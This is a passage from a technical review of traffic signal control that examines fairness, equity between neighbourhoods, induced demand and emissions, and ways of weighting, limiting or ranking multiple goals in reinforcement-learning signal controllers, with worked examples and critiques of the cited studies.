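Max-pressure control and other rules based on queue length can starve a side street too. If one car is waiting there and no others arrive behind it, the queue never grows, so the car never gains priority. *Delay-Based Traffic Signal Control for Throughput Optimality and Fairness* (Wu, Ghosal and colleagues, 2018) replaces the length of each queue with the time its first car has been waiting. If the first car in each of three main-road lanes has waited 20 seconds and all lanes discharge at the same rate, the side street gets a green once its first car has waited more than 60 seconds.

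Wu and colleagues proved that, at a single junction, this rule keeps queues stable at every level of traffic that the queue-based rule can handle. They then simulated a junction where the quietest lanes had a fifth of the traffic of the busiest. Compared with the queue-based rule, this rule raised Jain's fairness index by up to 0.3, or 0.4 when cars arrived in bursts, but made average queues slightly longer. When all lanes had equal traffic, average queues were almost the same under both rules. Liu and Gayah also tested a max-pressure rule based on delay, using data from cars that report their own positions. With up to 60% of cars reporting, it produced lower average delay and better equity than the other versions they tried.

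*FairSCOSCA* (Riehl, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) modifies a controller modeled on SCOOT and SCATS in two ways. The first takes into account waiting time on the conflicting approaches before lengthening the green for the busiest phase. In the printed formula, this can cancel an extension but can't shorten the existing green. The second helps drivers who have just missed a green. If they face a long wait, the controller ends the current green early and restores the time in the next cycle.

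They simulated an afternoon peak at five junctions on a main road in Esslingen, Germany, 20 times for each controller.

| Controller | Gini index of delay | Longest delay | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time | 0.641 | 2,677 s | 325 s |
| Max-pressure | 0.577 | 1,247 s | 145 s |
| SCOOT/SCATS model | 0.509 | 878 s | 127 s |
| With waiting time considered | 0.499 | 852 s | 114 s |
| With early switching | 0.496 | 808 s | 129 s |

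The fixed-time plan was both the least efficient and the least fair, so a city replacing a bad plan may not have to choose between efficiency and fairness. The SCOOT/SCATS model did fairly well without any fairness rule. Riehl and colleagues attribute this to its use of the degree of saturation, which tends to be lower for a phase that already has plenty of green, so the controller is less likely to give that phase more. Early switching gave the lowest values for both the Gini index and the longest delay, while considering waiting time gave the lowest average delay. The differences in longest delay among the last three rows are small compared with the variation between runs.

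Taking waiting time into account cut the median delay from 115 seconds to 98 for drivers who started on the main road, and from 138 to 129 for those who started on side roads. Both groups gained, but the gap between them grew to 31 seconds. Whether the change was fair depends on whether fairness is judged by the delay of the worse-off group or by the gap between the groups.

In the paper's more detailed table, however, average delay rises slightly for both groups, to 143 and 144 seconds, and the gap narrows. An overall average can't be lower than the averages of both groups, but the reported one is 114 seconds, so the two tables probably come from different runs. The claim that fairness didn't reduce efficiency in Esslingen is therefore uncertain.

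### Fairness in the reward

Raeis and Leon-Garcia trained an RL controller with a penalty that grows as each car waits. At time $t$, the reward is

$$r_t = -\sum_n \bigl(1 + \alpha(2d_n - 1)\bigr)$$

where $d_n$ is how long car $n$ has waited so far and $\alpha$ sets the importance of fairness. The sum of the first $w$ odd numbers is $w^2$, so a car that waits $w$ seconds in all subtracts $w + \alpha w^2$ from the undiscounted total. At $\alpha = 0$, the controller minimizes total waiting.

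In the example, the penalty is $120 + 14{,}400\alpha$ for keeping the lone car at red and $200 + 2{,}000\alpha$ for switching. Switching is better once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.0065. Raeis and Leon-Garcia used $\alpha = 2$ in their experiments, a very strong preference for fairness. At that setting, one 120-second wait carries the same penalty as about 138 waits of 10 seconds, so the controller would add nearly 1,400 vehicle-seconds of delay on the main road to spare one driver a 120-second wait.

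The learned controller was trained in SUMO at one junction, with steady traffic on the main road and bursts on the side street. Compared with $\alpha = 0$, the longest waits and the 95th-percentile wait were much shorter. In tests against max-pressure control and a rule-based actuated controller, the learned controller had the shortest maximum wait on the main road and did about as well as max-pressure on the side street. The paper gives no figure for any resulting increase in the average wait.

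Its second controller aims for fairness between roads instead of individual drivers. The reward penalizes long queues and any departure from a preset ratio of cars served, here 1.5 on the main road for each one on the side street. This is meant to stop surges on the side street from disrupting the main road. The paper therefore uses "fairness" to mean both protecting a few side-street drivers from main-road traffic and protecting the main road from side-street traffic.

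*FairLight* (2023) bases its fairness measure on an index of user satisfaction and reports better fairness and shorter average travel times than other RL controllers. In *Fair and Efficient Traffic Light Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) train a deep Q-network to reduce differences in waiting time while keeping throughput high. A thesis from the University of Ghardaia, *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control Using Reinforcement Learning and Simulation* (2026), puts Jain's index in the reward alongside delay, queues and throughput. The other terms are needed because a controller rewarded only for a high index could achieve one by making everyone wait equally long.

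Satheesh and Powell (2025), in *A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control*, limit how long a light may stay green and how many times in a row the controller may skip a light or a phase. If no green lasts more than 40 seconds, each change takes 5 seconds and no phase misses more than three turns in a row, a driver at the front of a queue waits about three minutes at most. But training penalizes the average share of lights that break a limit, so a rare long wait can still happen. Their method did 10 to 13% better than three other training methods, but that comparison doesn't measure how much the limits reduce efficiency.

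Starvation also occurs when software controls the cars instead of the signals. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (2025), the software controls when robot vehicles enter a junction, which holds back or releases the human drivers behind them. Without a fairness term, starvation lasted between 270 and 437 seconds, depending on the share of robot vehicles. A penalty for unfairness greatly shortened it without reducing overall efficiency.

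Several of these studies found that fairness left efficiency unchanged or even improved it. But adding a fairness goal can't reduce average delay if a controller already minimizes it as well as possible. When a fairer controller also has a lower average delay, the controller it was compared with hadn't fully minimized that delay. Measuring how much average delay fairness adds would require a series of controllers, all trained equally well, with the weight on fairness rising from zero.

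### Fairness over a whole trip

Suppose two commuters each drive through eight junctions. One follows a green wave and stops once, for 20 seconds. The other drives across the main roads and stops eight times, for 40 seconds each time, a total of 320 seconds. No wait is longer than 40 seconds, so every junction would meet a 60-second limit on each wait. A controller at one junction cannot measure how long a driver has already waited at the others unless cars report their own trips.

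The result also depends on how researchers adjust for trip length. A two-minute delay is 40% of a five-minute trip but less than 7% of a half-hour one. Riehl and colleagues describe an earlier RL study that measured the spread of delay as a share of travel time, and they also calculate delay per kilometer. Long trips often have less delay by that second measure. In the simulations in *C-EQ-ALINEA* (2026), which studies signals that meter cars onto a freeway, longer trips tended to lose less time per kilometer when the meters were off.

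The group that loses also varies. *Unequal Trips, Unequal Places* (2026) simulated fleets of autonomous cars on three real city networks, including one of Chicago with 18,702 nodes and demand taken from taxi records. Whether short or long trips suffered more depended on the city and on the software that coordinated the fleet. Among trips of similar length, the gaps between districts grew as demand rose, and they were larger when the study grouped trips by origin than by destination. The simulations did not include learned signals, but the results suggest that a city should check for differences between districts at its busiest hours.

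### How some districts could lose out

Equity between districts has two common meanings. *Time-Equitable Dynamic Tolling Scheme For Single Bottlenecks* (2020) uses "horizontal equity" for sharing costs and benefits strictly by cost or need. "Vertical equity" accounts for differences in income, class or race, for example by giving better transit to poorer areas where fewer people have an alternative. A signal program that treats every vehicle alike could still lack vertical equity.

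The order of installation can create unfairness between neighborhoods. Barth, Boriboonsomsin and colleagues, in *Intelligent Transportation System Solutions in Disadvantaged Communities*, write that early installations of traffic technology often go to affluent cities, which have more funding opportunities. The same could happen within a city, where the last districts to get the technology would keep their aging signal plans longer. Systems like Amap's would also have less data where fewer people use the app.

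New York City reports that its lowest-income neighborhoods received more street improvement projects per mile than others between 2014 and 2023, and that pedestrian deaths there fell by 34% on average. These figures show that a city can direct its spending toward poorer areas, but they don't show how New York times its signals, because the projects changed the layout of streets.

A green wave on a main road mostly helps people driving through a district, while residents have to cross that traffic. If the drivers come from richer suburbs, even a controller that counts every car equally will tend to make poorer people wait longer so that richer people wait less.

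Signals can also hold traffic outside a congested area, which engineers call perimeter control or gating. Suppose they hold 500 cars for two minutes each at the edge of a city center, and 5,000 cars inside each save 15 seconds. Total delay falls by 250 vehicle-minutes, but people living beside the queue get its noise and exhaust. Freeway metering raises the same issue on a smaller scale, since the queues form on the ramps, and *C-EQ-ALINEA* treats fairness between ramps as a separate goal.

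Drivers who meet long reds on a main road may cut through local streets, perhaps because a navigation app tells them to. The queue at the junction then gets shorter and the controller's reward goes up, although the cars have only moved to streets without detectors. This is the wrong-scope error again, and it won't show up in a simulator with fixed routes. *Time-Equitable Dynamic Tolling Scheme For Single Bottlenecks* describes the same effect with toll roads, where drivers avoiding the toll bring congestion and pollution to poorer neighborhoods. Long reds delay drivers rather than charging them, so a similar diversion is plausible, but this is an inference from tolls.

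### Six junctions in Seattle

Measurements of signal delay by income or race are very scarce. *Fine-grained Measurement of Vehicle Delay Fairness* (Buchnik, Kalvari and colleagues, 2025) calculates Gini indexes from real traffic data at more than 5,100 junctions in Rio de Janeiro, Hamburg and Seattle. It compares delays between movements at each junction, not between neighborhoods. The work suggests that a city could compare drivers' delays between neighborhoods by matching delay data to census records.

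The closest thing to a direct test is *Crossing Rainier Avenue* (Bronnum, Brundage and colleagues, 2013), a small study by public health students at the University of Washington. They watched six junctions with conventional signals for a total of 21.5 hours. Four were on Rainier Avenue South, a freight and commuter route that runs through two neighborhoods with median household incomes of about $46,000 and $48,000. The other two were in Ballard, where the median was about $72,000.

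Pedestrians waited an average of 43 to 55 seconds, with no statistically significant difference between junctions or neighborhoods. They had more time to cross in Ballard, an average of 23 seconds compared with about 17 and 20 in the poorer neighborhoods, but that difference came from a single five-way junction. At the other Ballard junction, they had about 17 seconds.

The result is stronger when road width is taken into account. To finish crossing in time, pedestrians had to walk at 2.0 to 2.8 feet per second in Ballard and 3.1 to 3.9 on Rainier Avenue. At two of the Rainier junctions, the required pace was above the 3.5 feet (about 1.1 meters) per second recently adopted in the national standard, though the city was still updating its signals. Bronnum and colleagues didn't choose the junctions at random, and they warn against applying the results elsewhere. The study is also more than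 a decade old. There seems to be no comparable study of a learned controller, so nobody knows whether RL would widen or narrow such differences.

### Efficiency first, or a minimum for everyone

The argument for putting efficiency first is that waiting time is a loss whoever bears it. In the side-street example, being fair to one driver adds 80 seconds to everyone's combined wait. Someone who didn't know which of the 21 drivers they would be might reasonably choose the plan with the lowest average wait, an argument associated with the economist John Harsanyi. Drivers also take turns, since someone stuck on a side street in the morning may be on the main road by the afternoon. Near capacity, extra switching can delay everybody. Ten extra switches to a side street and back each hour, with 5-second intergreens, take 100 seconds, or almost 3% of the hour.

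Supporters of a guaranteed minimum reply that one wait of two minutes is worse than twelve waits of ten seconds. A red light is also an order from a public authority, and people who must obey it can expect a turn. Riehl and colleagues add that drivers often see very long waits as unfair and may respond by running the red. When traffic is not close to capacity, the guarantee adds little delay. If ten side-street cars an hour each add 200 vehicle-seconds of delay to a main road carrying 1,200 cars an hour, main-road drivers lose less than two seconds each on average.

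At a single junction with capacity to spare, the case for a minimum therefore looks stronger, with the rest of the green time allocated for efficiency. A minimum for a district is harder to define. Limiting each wait doesn't address a queue held at the district's edge or traffic diverted through its streets, and taking turns doesn't help residents who live beside the same road every day.

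## Induced demand and emissions

If new signal timings make driving quicker, people may drive more, an effect called induced demand. This matters most for emissions, because smoother traffic burns less fuel per kilometer, but every extra kilometer driven offsets part of the saving.

### New traffic and moved traffic

A road that gets faster can attract traffic in several ways, only some of which increase total driving in the city.

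| What a traveler changes | Traffic on the faster road | Driving across the city |
|---|---|---|
| Route | More | About the same |
| Hour | More at the peak | About the same |
| Means of travel, from bus, bicycle or foot to car | More | More |
| Destination, to a shop or job farther away | More | More |
| Number of trips | More | More |

The US Federal Highway Administration's *Travel and Emissions Impacts of Highway Operations Strategies* describes changes in route, time of day and mode of travel as only apparent induced demand. But someone who switches from the bus to a car adds emissions, because the bus usually runs anyway. Long waits at crossings could also add emissions by discouraging short walks. Over several years, people may also buy another car, take a more distant job or move farther out.

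Traffic counts don't distinguish new traffic from moved traffic. Day, Brennan and colleagues (2010), in *Quantifying Benefits of Traffic Signal Retiming*, found the same problem with pedestrians. After a junction in West Lafayette, Indiana, got an all-pedestrian phase, use of the pedestrian signal rose by 9%. They attribute the rise to people who had previously crossed mid-block, so people probably weren't walking more.

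### From new highway lanes to retimed signals

The best-known evidence on induced demand comes from road building. In *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, Duranton and Turner (2011) found that driving in US cities increases in proportion to the length of interstate highway lanes, and probably increases a little more slowly with other kinds of road. A city with 10% more interstate lanes therefore gets about 10% more traffic on them and has much the same congestion. The extra driving came from residents who drove more, commercial traffic and people moving to the city, and little of it was diverted from other types of road.

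Experts disagree about whether better signals have the same effect. FHWA sees no reason in principle to expect a difference, since drivers respond to a faster trip however the city achieves it. Skabardonis (2021), in *Environmental Impacts of Congestion Management Strategies*, writes that temporary extra lanes, such as a road shoulder opened at rush hour, don't induce demand, although permanent lanes typically do. Retimed signals resemble temporary lanes if they help mainly at busy hours. Many rush-hour drivers are going to work, and a quicker trip won't make them commute more often. A new highway can also open up land for building, which a new timing plan rarely does.

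FHWA is probably right about the principle, but the effect of signals should usually be smaller. Signals add capacity only at junctions, and the time they save is often a small part of a whole trip. Duranton and Turner's result also relates traffic to lanes, so applying it to signals requires converting better timing into extra road. FHWA estimated that cutting signal delay by 25% is equivalent to adding 7% to a road's capacity. That conversion comes from a formula for how traffic slows as a road fills up, and it doesn't show that drivers would respond to better timing as they do to new lanes.

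### After engineers retimed a highway in Indiana

There is little direct evidence on whether better signal timing attracts more traffic. In Noblesville, Indiana, engineers adjusted the offsets in a highway's Saturday timing plan, without machine learning, and travel time fell by 1.9 minutes, or 20%. Day and colleagues then checked 21 months of vehicle counts for extra traffic. After they corrected for the season, traffic was slightly higher than before, but the difference was not statistically significant.

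This result doesn't rule out induced demand. Economists measure induced demand with an elasticity, the percentage change in travel for each 1% change in travel time. If a typical whole trip took 30 minutes, drivers saved about 6% of that time. With an elasticity of −0.5, traffic would grow by about 3%, which ordinary variation between Saturdays could easily hide. Few people would change jobs or move house because one road had become quicker on Saturdays, so this was also a weak test of long-term effects.

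FHWA studied Atlanta freeways that got ramp meters and better incident management. Where trips became faster, traffic didn't noticeably increase over more than a year. This fits the Indiana result, but ramp meters delay cars before they enter a freeway, so they could discourage some of the traffic that a faster freeway attracts.

Regional computer models can separate new traffic from existing traffic that has moved. FHWA used a model of the San Francisco Bay Area that predicts where, when and how people travel. FHWA represented adaptive signals in two counties by giving their main roads 7% more capacity, without specifying a controller. The table shows the modeled changes for the period from 6 to 10 a.m.

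| | Main roads in the two counties | Whole region |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle-miles | +0.6% | +0.04% |
| Vehicle-hours | −4.6% | −0.6% |
| Carbon dioxide | −1.8% | −0.13% |

Those main roads gained about 20,700 vehicle-miles, but the region as a whole gained only 12,500. About 40% of the growth on the main roads was therefore traffic that had moved from other roads, and some of the rest may have moved from other hours.

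These figures allow for changes in travel habits but not for new housing or jobs. FHWA also ran longer-term tests in which land use could change too, covering several strategies, mostly for freeways. Regional emissions ranged from 1.5% lower to 1.0% higher, depending on the strategy. Packages that relieved a lot of congestion still had a small emissions benefit, while ramp meters alone slightly increased carbon dioxide.

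### How much extra driving cancels the saving

Suppose new timings make trips 5% quicker and cut emissions per kilometer by 6%. If $e$ is the cut in emissions per kilometer and $g$ is the growth in traffic, total emissions change by

$$(1-e)(1+g) - 1$$

The growth in traffic is the 5% time saving multiplied by the size of the elasticity.

| Elasticity | Growth in traffic | Change in total emissions |
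|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | −6.0% |
| −0.2 | 1.0% | −5.1% |
| −0.5 | 2.5% | −3.7% |
| −1 | 5.0% | −1.3% |

The saving disappears when $g = e/(1-e)$, which is about 6.4% here and would require an elasticity of about −1.3. The formula leaves out how the extra cars slow traffic down again, which discourages some of the growth but also raises emissions per kilometer.

FHWA modeled a more detailed case on El Camino Real, a main road south of San Francisco. Software optimized the cycle, splits and offsets of 15 signals along 3.24 miles. The modeled travel time for the whole section fell from 691 seconds to 589, and fuel use in the morning peak hour fell from 699 gallons to 614. FHWA then added 3% more through traffic, based on an elasticity of about −0.2, and fuel use rose to 632 gallons, which erased about a fifth of the saving. With 10% more traffic, fuel use was 677 gallons and about three-quarters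 of the saving was gone. If that trend continued, traffic growth of about 13% would cancel the saving.

Long-term elasticities are usually larger because people have time to change where they live and work. A federal highway-planning model uses −1.0, which is high compared with two other studies that FHWA reviewed. At that elasticity, the 15% time saving on El Camino Real would increase traffic by 15% and raise fuel use above its old level. But if a driver's whole trip takes half an hour, the 102 seconds saved are less than 6% of it. Traffic would then grow by less than 6%, and fuel use would stay about 7% below its old level.

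Which of these calculations to use depends partly on how much of the city is retimed. Retiming one road affects a small part of most trips, while a citywide system affects nearly every junction on the way. A pilot that attracts hardly any new traffic therefore doesn't show that the same software would attract as little across the city.

### What the extra trips are worth

Extra trips also benefit the people who make them. Someone may take a better job or visit a relative more often. If a new highway fills up until it is as slow as before, most of its benefit to travelers comes from these extra trips.

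Economists usually value a new trip at about half the time saving that existing drivers get, because new drivers' gains range from nearly the full saving, for those who almost made the trip before, to almost nothing, for those the faster road only just persuaded. On El Camino Real, FHWA put the benefit to drivers at $987 in the peak hour if traffic stayed the same. With 3% more traffic, existing drivers gained $955 because the road was a little slower, and new drivers gained about $15. Induced demand therefore reduced the total benefit to drivers by less than 2%.

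The new trips also impose costs on other people. FHWA's estimates for air pollution, noise and greenhouse gases total about 20.8 cents a mile. At that rate, the 226 extra vehicle-miles would cost about $47 an hour, roughly three times what the new drivers gain. The air pollution estimate dates from 1995, and newer cars are cleaner, so the true figure may be lower. The retiming still has a large net benefit, because existing drivers gain much more than the new trips cost.

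A city with a climate target may care more about the extra fuel than about this balance. The International Transport Forum's *Enhanced signalling* recommends combining better signals with measures to manage demand, so that emissions fall. It adds that signals can speed up buses and bicycles, which could draw people out of cars. If a city gives the green time it saves to buses and pedestrians, driving gets no faster, and most of the incentive to drive more disappears.

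### Why studies of learned signals miss the effect

Most simulations of RL signals can't show induced demand, because researchers fix the trips in advance. *Real-time traffic signal optimization for urban mobility*, for example, simulates about 1,200, 1,800 or 3,600 trips an hour on a 16-junction grid, however well the signals work. Street trials could detect new traffic, but most are too short. Traffic-R1's trial switched between RL and manual control every week, so drivers never had a lasting improvement to respond to.

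A controller couldn't learn to avoid induced demand even if it trained on a real street for years. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a decision every ten seconds, a penalty 75 minutes away counts about 1% as much as an immediate one. Extra traffic may take months or years to appear, too late for training to link it to the decisions that caused it.

The reward also affects whether traffic growth counts as success. Additional cars raise a throughput reward as long as the junction can clear them, but they lower a total-delay reward. They don't change a reward based on average speed until they slow the traffic down.

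Researchers could test for induced demand by connecting the signal simulator to a model of travel choices:

1. Train the signals on today's trips and record the travel times.
2. Use those times to predict which trips people would make, when and by what means.
3. Run the signals with the new trips, retraining them if necessary.
4. Repeat until the trips and the travel times settle down.

A slower version of the same loop could include new housing and jobs. FHWA and Skabardonis call for combined models of this kind. FHWA found no existing model that did everything it needed, so it took predicted traffic growth from the Bay Area model and applied it to a simulation of a freeway corridor in San Diego.

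### How researchers estimate emissions

Most published estimates of savings come from models and cover only the roads with new timings. *Impacts of Traffic Operations Strategies on Passenger Vehicle Use* (Rodier, Handy and Boarnet, 2014) reviews four studies of signal coordination, in Salt Lake City, Antwerp, Beijing and a Paris suburb. Only the Paris study used vehicle movements recorded on the street. None accounted for induced demand, so Rodier and colleagues think the studies probably overstate the savings.

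Google makes the widest claims, for its advisory system Green Light. Google Research's *Green Light* reports potential reductions of up to 30% in stops and 10% in greenhouse gas emissions. According to *Project Green Light's work to reduce urban emissions using AI* (Matias, 2023), Google estimated the reduction in stops by comparing traffic patterns before and after changes in 2022 and 2023. It then calculated emissions with a US Department of Energy model that treats all traffic as one type of fuel-burning vehicle.

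North Carolina's transportation department instead measured emissions from cars as they drove along two roads in the town of Cary before and after the signals were retimed. This method takes a lot of driving. *Effect of arterial signalization and level of service* used 824 one-way trips and about 100 hours of data from eight gasoline vehicles.

| Source | Change in emissions | Method | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
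| Rodier and colleagues, four studies | Down 1 to 10% | Mostly simulated | Treated roads |
| Google Research | Down by up to 10% | Stops estimated from Maps data, emissions modeled | Coordinated junctions |
| NCDOT, first road | No significant change | Measured in traffic | One road |
| FHWA, adaptive signals | Down 0.13% | Modeled, with changes in travel | Whole region |

Google's figures of 30% fewer stops and 10% lower emissions are consistent with each other. The company estimates that about half of emissions at junctions come from stopping and starting, so 30% fewer stops could cut those emissions by up to 15%. The 10% figure is the upper end of Google's estimate and applies to emissions at those junctions, not a city's total. It is also based on one type of vehicle, so it could overstate the saving where many cars are electric. Google sends cities an impact report a few weeks after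 a change, which is too early to detect most long-term induced demand.

In North Carolina, retiming the first road didn't significantly change traffic flow either, so the test shows that retiming can fail, not that smoother traffic leaves emissions unchanged. NCDOT did estimate substantially lower emissions in uncongested than in congested traffic on the same route.

### Rewards built for low emissions

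Some researchers have designed RL rewards with emissions in mind. The reward in *Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control* is

$$R_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} m_i v_i$$

where $M$ is the number of vehicles near the junction, $m_i$ is the mass of each one and $v_i$ is its speed. If every vehicle has the same mass, this is simply average speed. Emissions don't appear in the formula.

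In a SUMO simulation of one junction, traffic under this controller emitted 14.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide per run, compared with 28.4 under a controller with a waiting-time reward and 16.2 under one rewarded for reducing waiting time. The 49% improvement over the waiting-time controller mostly reflects how badly that controller worked, since it let through only 381 vehicles, compared with 664. The 12% improvement over the other controller is a fairer comparison, but each average comes from only three random seeds, and that controller's results varied by almost as much as the difference.

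In a further test with different vehicle masses, a bus counted as eight cars and a truck as five. This makes some sense for fuel, because a heavy vehicle needs more energy to get moving again, but it also counts an empty bus the same as a full one. Emissions were only 2% lower than with the reward for reducing waiting time, a difference far smaller than the variation in the results.

Simulated savings can look even larger on a single road. *The impact of deep reinforcement learning based traffic signal* (2025) reports a reduction of up to 54.9% on one busy link, but that result doesn't represent a whole network or city. FHWA also warns that researchers usually calibrate traffic simulators to match overall flow, not the acceleration of individual cars. Emissions depend heavily on acceleration, so simulated totals are less reliable than comparisons between controllers.

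Including estimated emissions in the reward can still leave a car at red indefinitely if discounting is steep, just as a queue reward can. Suppose a waiting car emits 4 grams of carbon dioxide every ten seconds and needs 40 grams to get back up to speed. With a decision every ten seconds and a discount factor of 0.8, an endless wait counts as only 20 grams, so the controller gets a higher reward by never letting the car go.

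## Weights, limits and priorities as ways to state the missing goals

An engineer who wants a controller to account for pedestrians, bus passengers or crash risk can add the missing goal to the reward with a weight, set a limit on it, or rank the goals so that one always comes before another. These methods may give similar signal timings in light traffic but very different ones at rush hour.

### Five pedestrians and sixty cars

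Suppose five people are waiting to cross a road. Running the pedestrian phase now would delay 60 cars by 15 seconds each, a total of 900 seconds, and save each pedestrian 60 seconds, a total of 300. A controller that minimizes total delay leaves the pedestrians at the curb. If the reward multiplies pedestrians' time by a weight $w$, the phase is worth running when

$$300w \ge 900$$

so $w$ has to be at least 3. With 120 cars, traffic loses 1,800 seconds and the weight has to be at least 6. A city that chose a weight of 4 would get a crossing that serves these five people at midday and ignores them at rush hour.

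A 60-second cap on pedestrians' waits holds at both levels of traffic because it doesn't depend on the number of cars, but it makes drivers wait longer. If people keep arriving at the curb, the walk signal has to come on about once a minute. If each pedestrian phase takes 20 seconds, a lane that could carry 1,800 cars an hour now carries 1,200. With 1,300 cars an hour arriving during the rush, the queue grows by 100 cars an hour.

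### Weighted sums and the Pareto frontier

IntelliLight's reward is a weighted sum of six quantities, and the same method can combine separate goals. If $J_i(\pi)$ measures how well policy $\pi$ does on goal $i$ over the long run, training looks for

$$\max_\pi \sum_i w_i J_i(\pi)$$

According to *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most multi-objective signal controllers assign weights to their objectives, and finding good weights often takes extensive tuning.

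The weights select a point on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where one goal can improve only if another gets worse. A badly timed signal isn't on the frontier, so replacing it can help everyone at first. But a weighted sum can't select every point on the frontier, as three invented timing plans illustrate.

| Plan | Average vehicle delay | Average pedestrian wait |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 s | 60 s |
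| B | 22 s | 40 s |
| C | 30 s | 10 s |

No plan beats another on both vehicle delay and pedestrian waiting. Plan B never has the lowest weighted total, whatever the weight on pedestrian waiting. When an engineer raises that weight past 0.4, the plan with the lowest total changes from A to C, and vehicle delay triples. An engineer who instead limited the average pedestrian wait to 45 seconds would choose B. Running plan A 40% of the time and plan C the rest would do better than B on average, with 22 seconds for vehicles and 30 for pedestrians, but pedestrians would often face plan A's long waits.

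### Learning to stay within a limit

In constrained RL, the engineer states the limit and training finds the weight. The problem is

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le c$$

where $J_R$ is the ordinary reward, $J_C$ is a cost such as pedestrian waiting, and $c$ is the limit on it. The usual method subtracts the excess cost from the reward, multiplied by a number $\lambda$ called a Lagrange multiplier, and adjusts $\lambda$ as training goes on:

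$$\max_\pi \; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - c), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - c)\bigr)$$

Here $\eta$ sets how fast the multiplier changes. Suppose the limit is an average wait of 40 seconds, $\eta$ is 0.05 and $\lambda$ starts at zero.

1. The controller trains on vehicle delay alone, and pedestrians wait 70 seconds. That is 30 over the limit, so $\lambda$ rises to 1.5.
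2. Pedestrian waiting now reduces the reward, and the wait falls to 50 seconds. That is still 10 over, so $\lambda$ rises to 2.
3. The wait falls to 40 seconds, and $\lambda$ stops rising. If the wait drops below the limit, $\lambda$ falls and vehicles get some green time back.

*Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers constrained RL in general, traces the Pareto frontier from a single trained model by manually setting the multiplier to a range of values after training.

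This kind of limit applies to an average. If 30 people wait 20 seconds at quiet times and 10 wait 100 seconds at rush hour, the average is 40 seconds and the controller has met its limit. The cap in the example of the five pedestrians was stronger because it applied to each person's wait.

Satheesh and Powell used a learned multiplier for their limits on long greens and skipped phases. In their New York network of 48 junctions with 12 lights each, a single light that is always over its limit adds less than 0.2 percentage points to the average violation rate that training penalizes. Their controller had the fewest violations in almost every test, but it didn't eliminate them. It cut average delay by only 2.7% compared with its closest rival, which used a fixed penalty, and in one Hangzhou test its delay was almost 18% higher. They suggest making the limits hard in future work.

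### Strict priorities

With a strict order, the controller considers a lower goal only when choosing among policies that do equally well on the higher ones:

$$\Pi_1 = \arg\max_{\pi} J_1(\pi), \qquad \Pi_2 = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi_1} J_2(\pi)$$

Researchers call this order lexicographic because it works like a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that a single reward generally can't express such an order straightforwardly. With ordinary weights, a large enough gain on the lower goal can outweigh a small loss on the higher one.

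The ranking that puts trains ahead of fire engines is a strict order, which works because a request is either present or absent. Waiting times almost never tie, so a controller that put pedestrian waiting first would keep the walk signal on permanently, however long cars waited. The usual remedy is to set a threshold at which the first goal counts as met. For example, once the average pedestrian wait is below 40 seconds, the controller minimizes vehicle delay.

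A priority order with one threshold that the controller can meet is the same as a constraint. The two differ when a city sets several limits that can't all hold at once, such as short waits for both pedestrians and buses on a crowded road. A priority order determines which limit the controller relaxes, while under constraints the multipliers for the unmet limits keep rising.

Training for a strict order of priorities is also harder. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* proves that its own algorithms converge, but *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) describes earlier methods as heuristics without guarantees, because the Bellman equation doesn't apply to them. Some of those methods could fail to reach the goal.

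### Person-delay

Person-delay adds up delay over people instead of vehicles:

$$D = \sum_v o_v d_v$$

where $o_v$ is the number of people in vehicle $v$ and $d_v$ is its delay. A bus with 50 passengers then counts 50 times as much as a car with only a driver, and nobody has to choose a special weight for buses. *HumanLight* (2023) applies the principle to ridesharing, so that fuller cars get more priority.

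Counting people instead of vehicles can make a pedestrian phase harder to justify. If the 60 cars in the earlier example carry an average of 1.5 people each, the phase delays drivers and passengers by 1,350 person-seconds, and the weight on pedestrians' time has to be 4.5 instead of 3 to offset that delay. Using person-delay helps pedestrians if the old reward left them out, but it doesn't favor them over people in cars.

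A controller also needs data on how many people each vehicle carries. Zhang, Nassir and Haghani (2026), in *Spatio-temporal dual-stage hypergraph MARL for human-centric multimodal corridor traffic signal control*, mention cameras that estimate how many people are in a car and models that predict the number of passengers on a bus. In their simulation, they drew the numbers at random, with one to five people per car. That averages three, but many real cars carry only the driver, so the simulation probably gives cars too much weight relative to buses and trams.

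The RL reward penalizes the number of people in stopped vehicles at six junctions along a tram line. In the rush-hour scenario, an average of 760 people were stopped at any moment, compared with 1,489 under fixed-time control. Trams waited 91 seconds instead of 127, but buses waited about as long under both kinds of control. In a scenario with afternoon school traffic, buses waited 437 seconds, compared with 368 under fixed-time control. All runs used the same random seed, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

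The reward leaves out pedestrians and cyclists, although the paper discusses ways to count pedestrians. Even a reward that counted everyone would give an ambulance only the weight of the two or three people inside. It would also count a one-minute delay as one minute lost for a passenger who then misses a connection and waits half an hour for the next bus.

### A bus weight that operators can change

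A city may want to give buses more priority at rush hour than at night. Adam and Schmidtner (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Runtime-Tunable Transit Signal Priority*, trained a controller that takes the weight as an input, so an operator can change it without retraining. For each phase $a$ in situation $s$, a network makes one estimate for bus delay and another for the delay of all vehicles. The controller picks the phase with the highest

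$$w\,Q_{\text{bus}}(s,a,w) + (1-w)\,Q_{\text{all}}(s,a,w)$$

where $w$ is between 0 and 1. The second estimate includes a penalty if the worst-off tenth of other vehicles near the junction have delays averaging more than 120 seconds. Adam and Schmidtner trained a separate controller for each of 13 simulated junctions in US cities. The table gives average delays in seconds at two of them.

| Junction and control | Buses | Other vehicles | Worst-off tenth of other vehicles |
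|---|---|---|---|
| New York, fixed-time | 23.2 | 23.2 | 68.9 |
| New York, bus weight 0.3 | 16.6 | 10.1 | 57.9 |
| New York, bus weight 0.7 | 11.3 | 12.3 | 61.5 |
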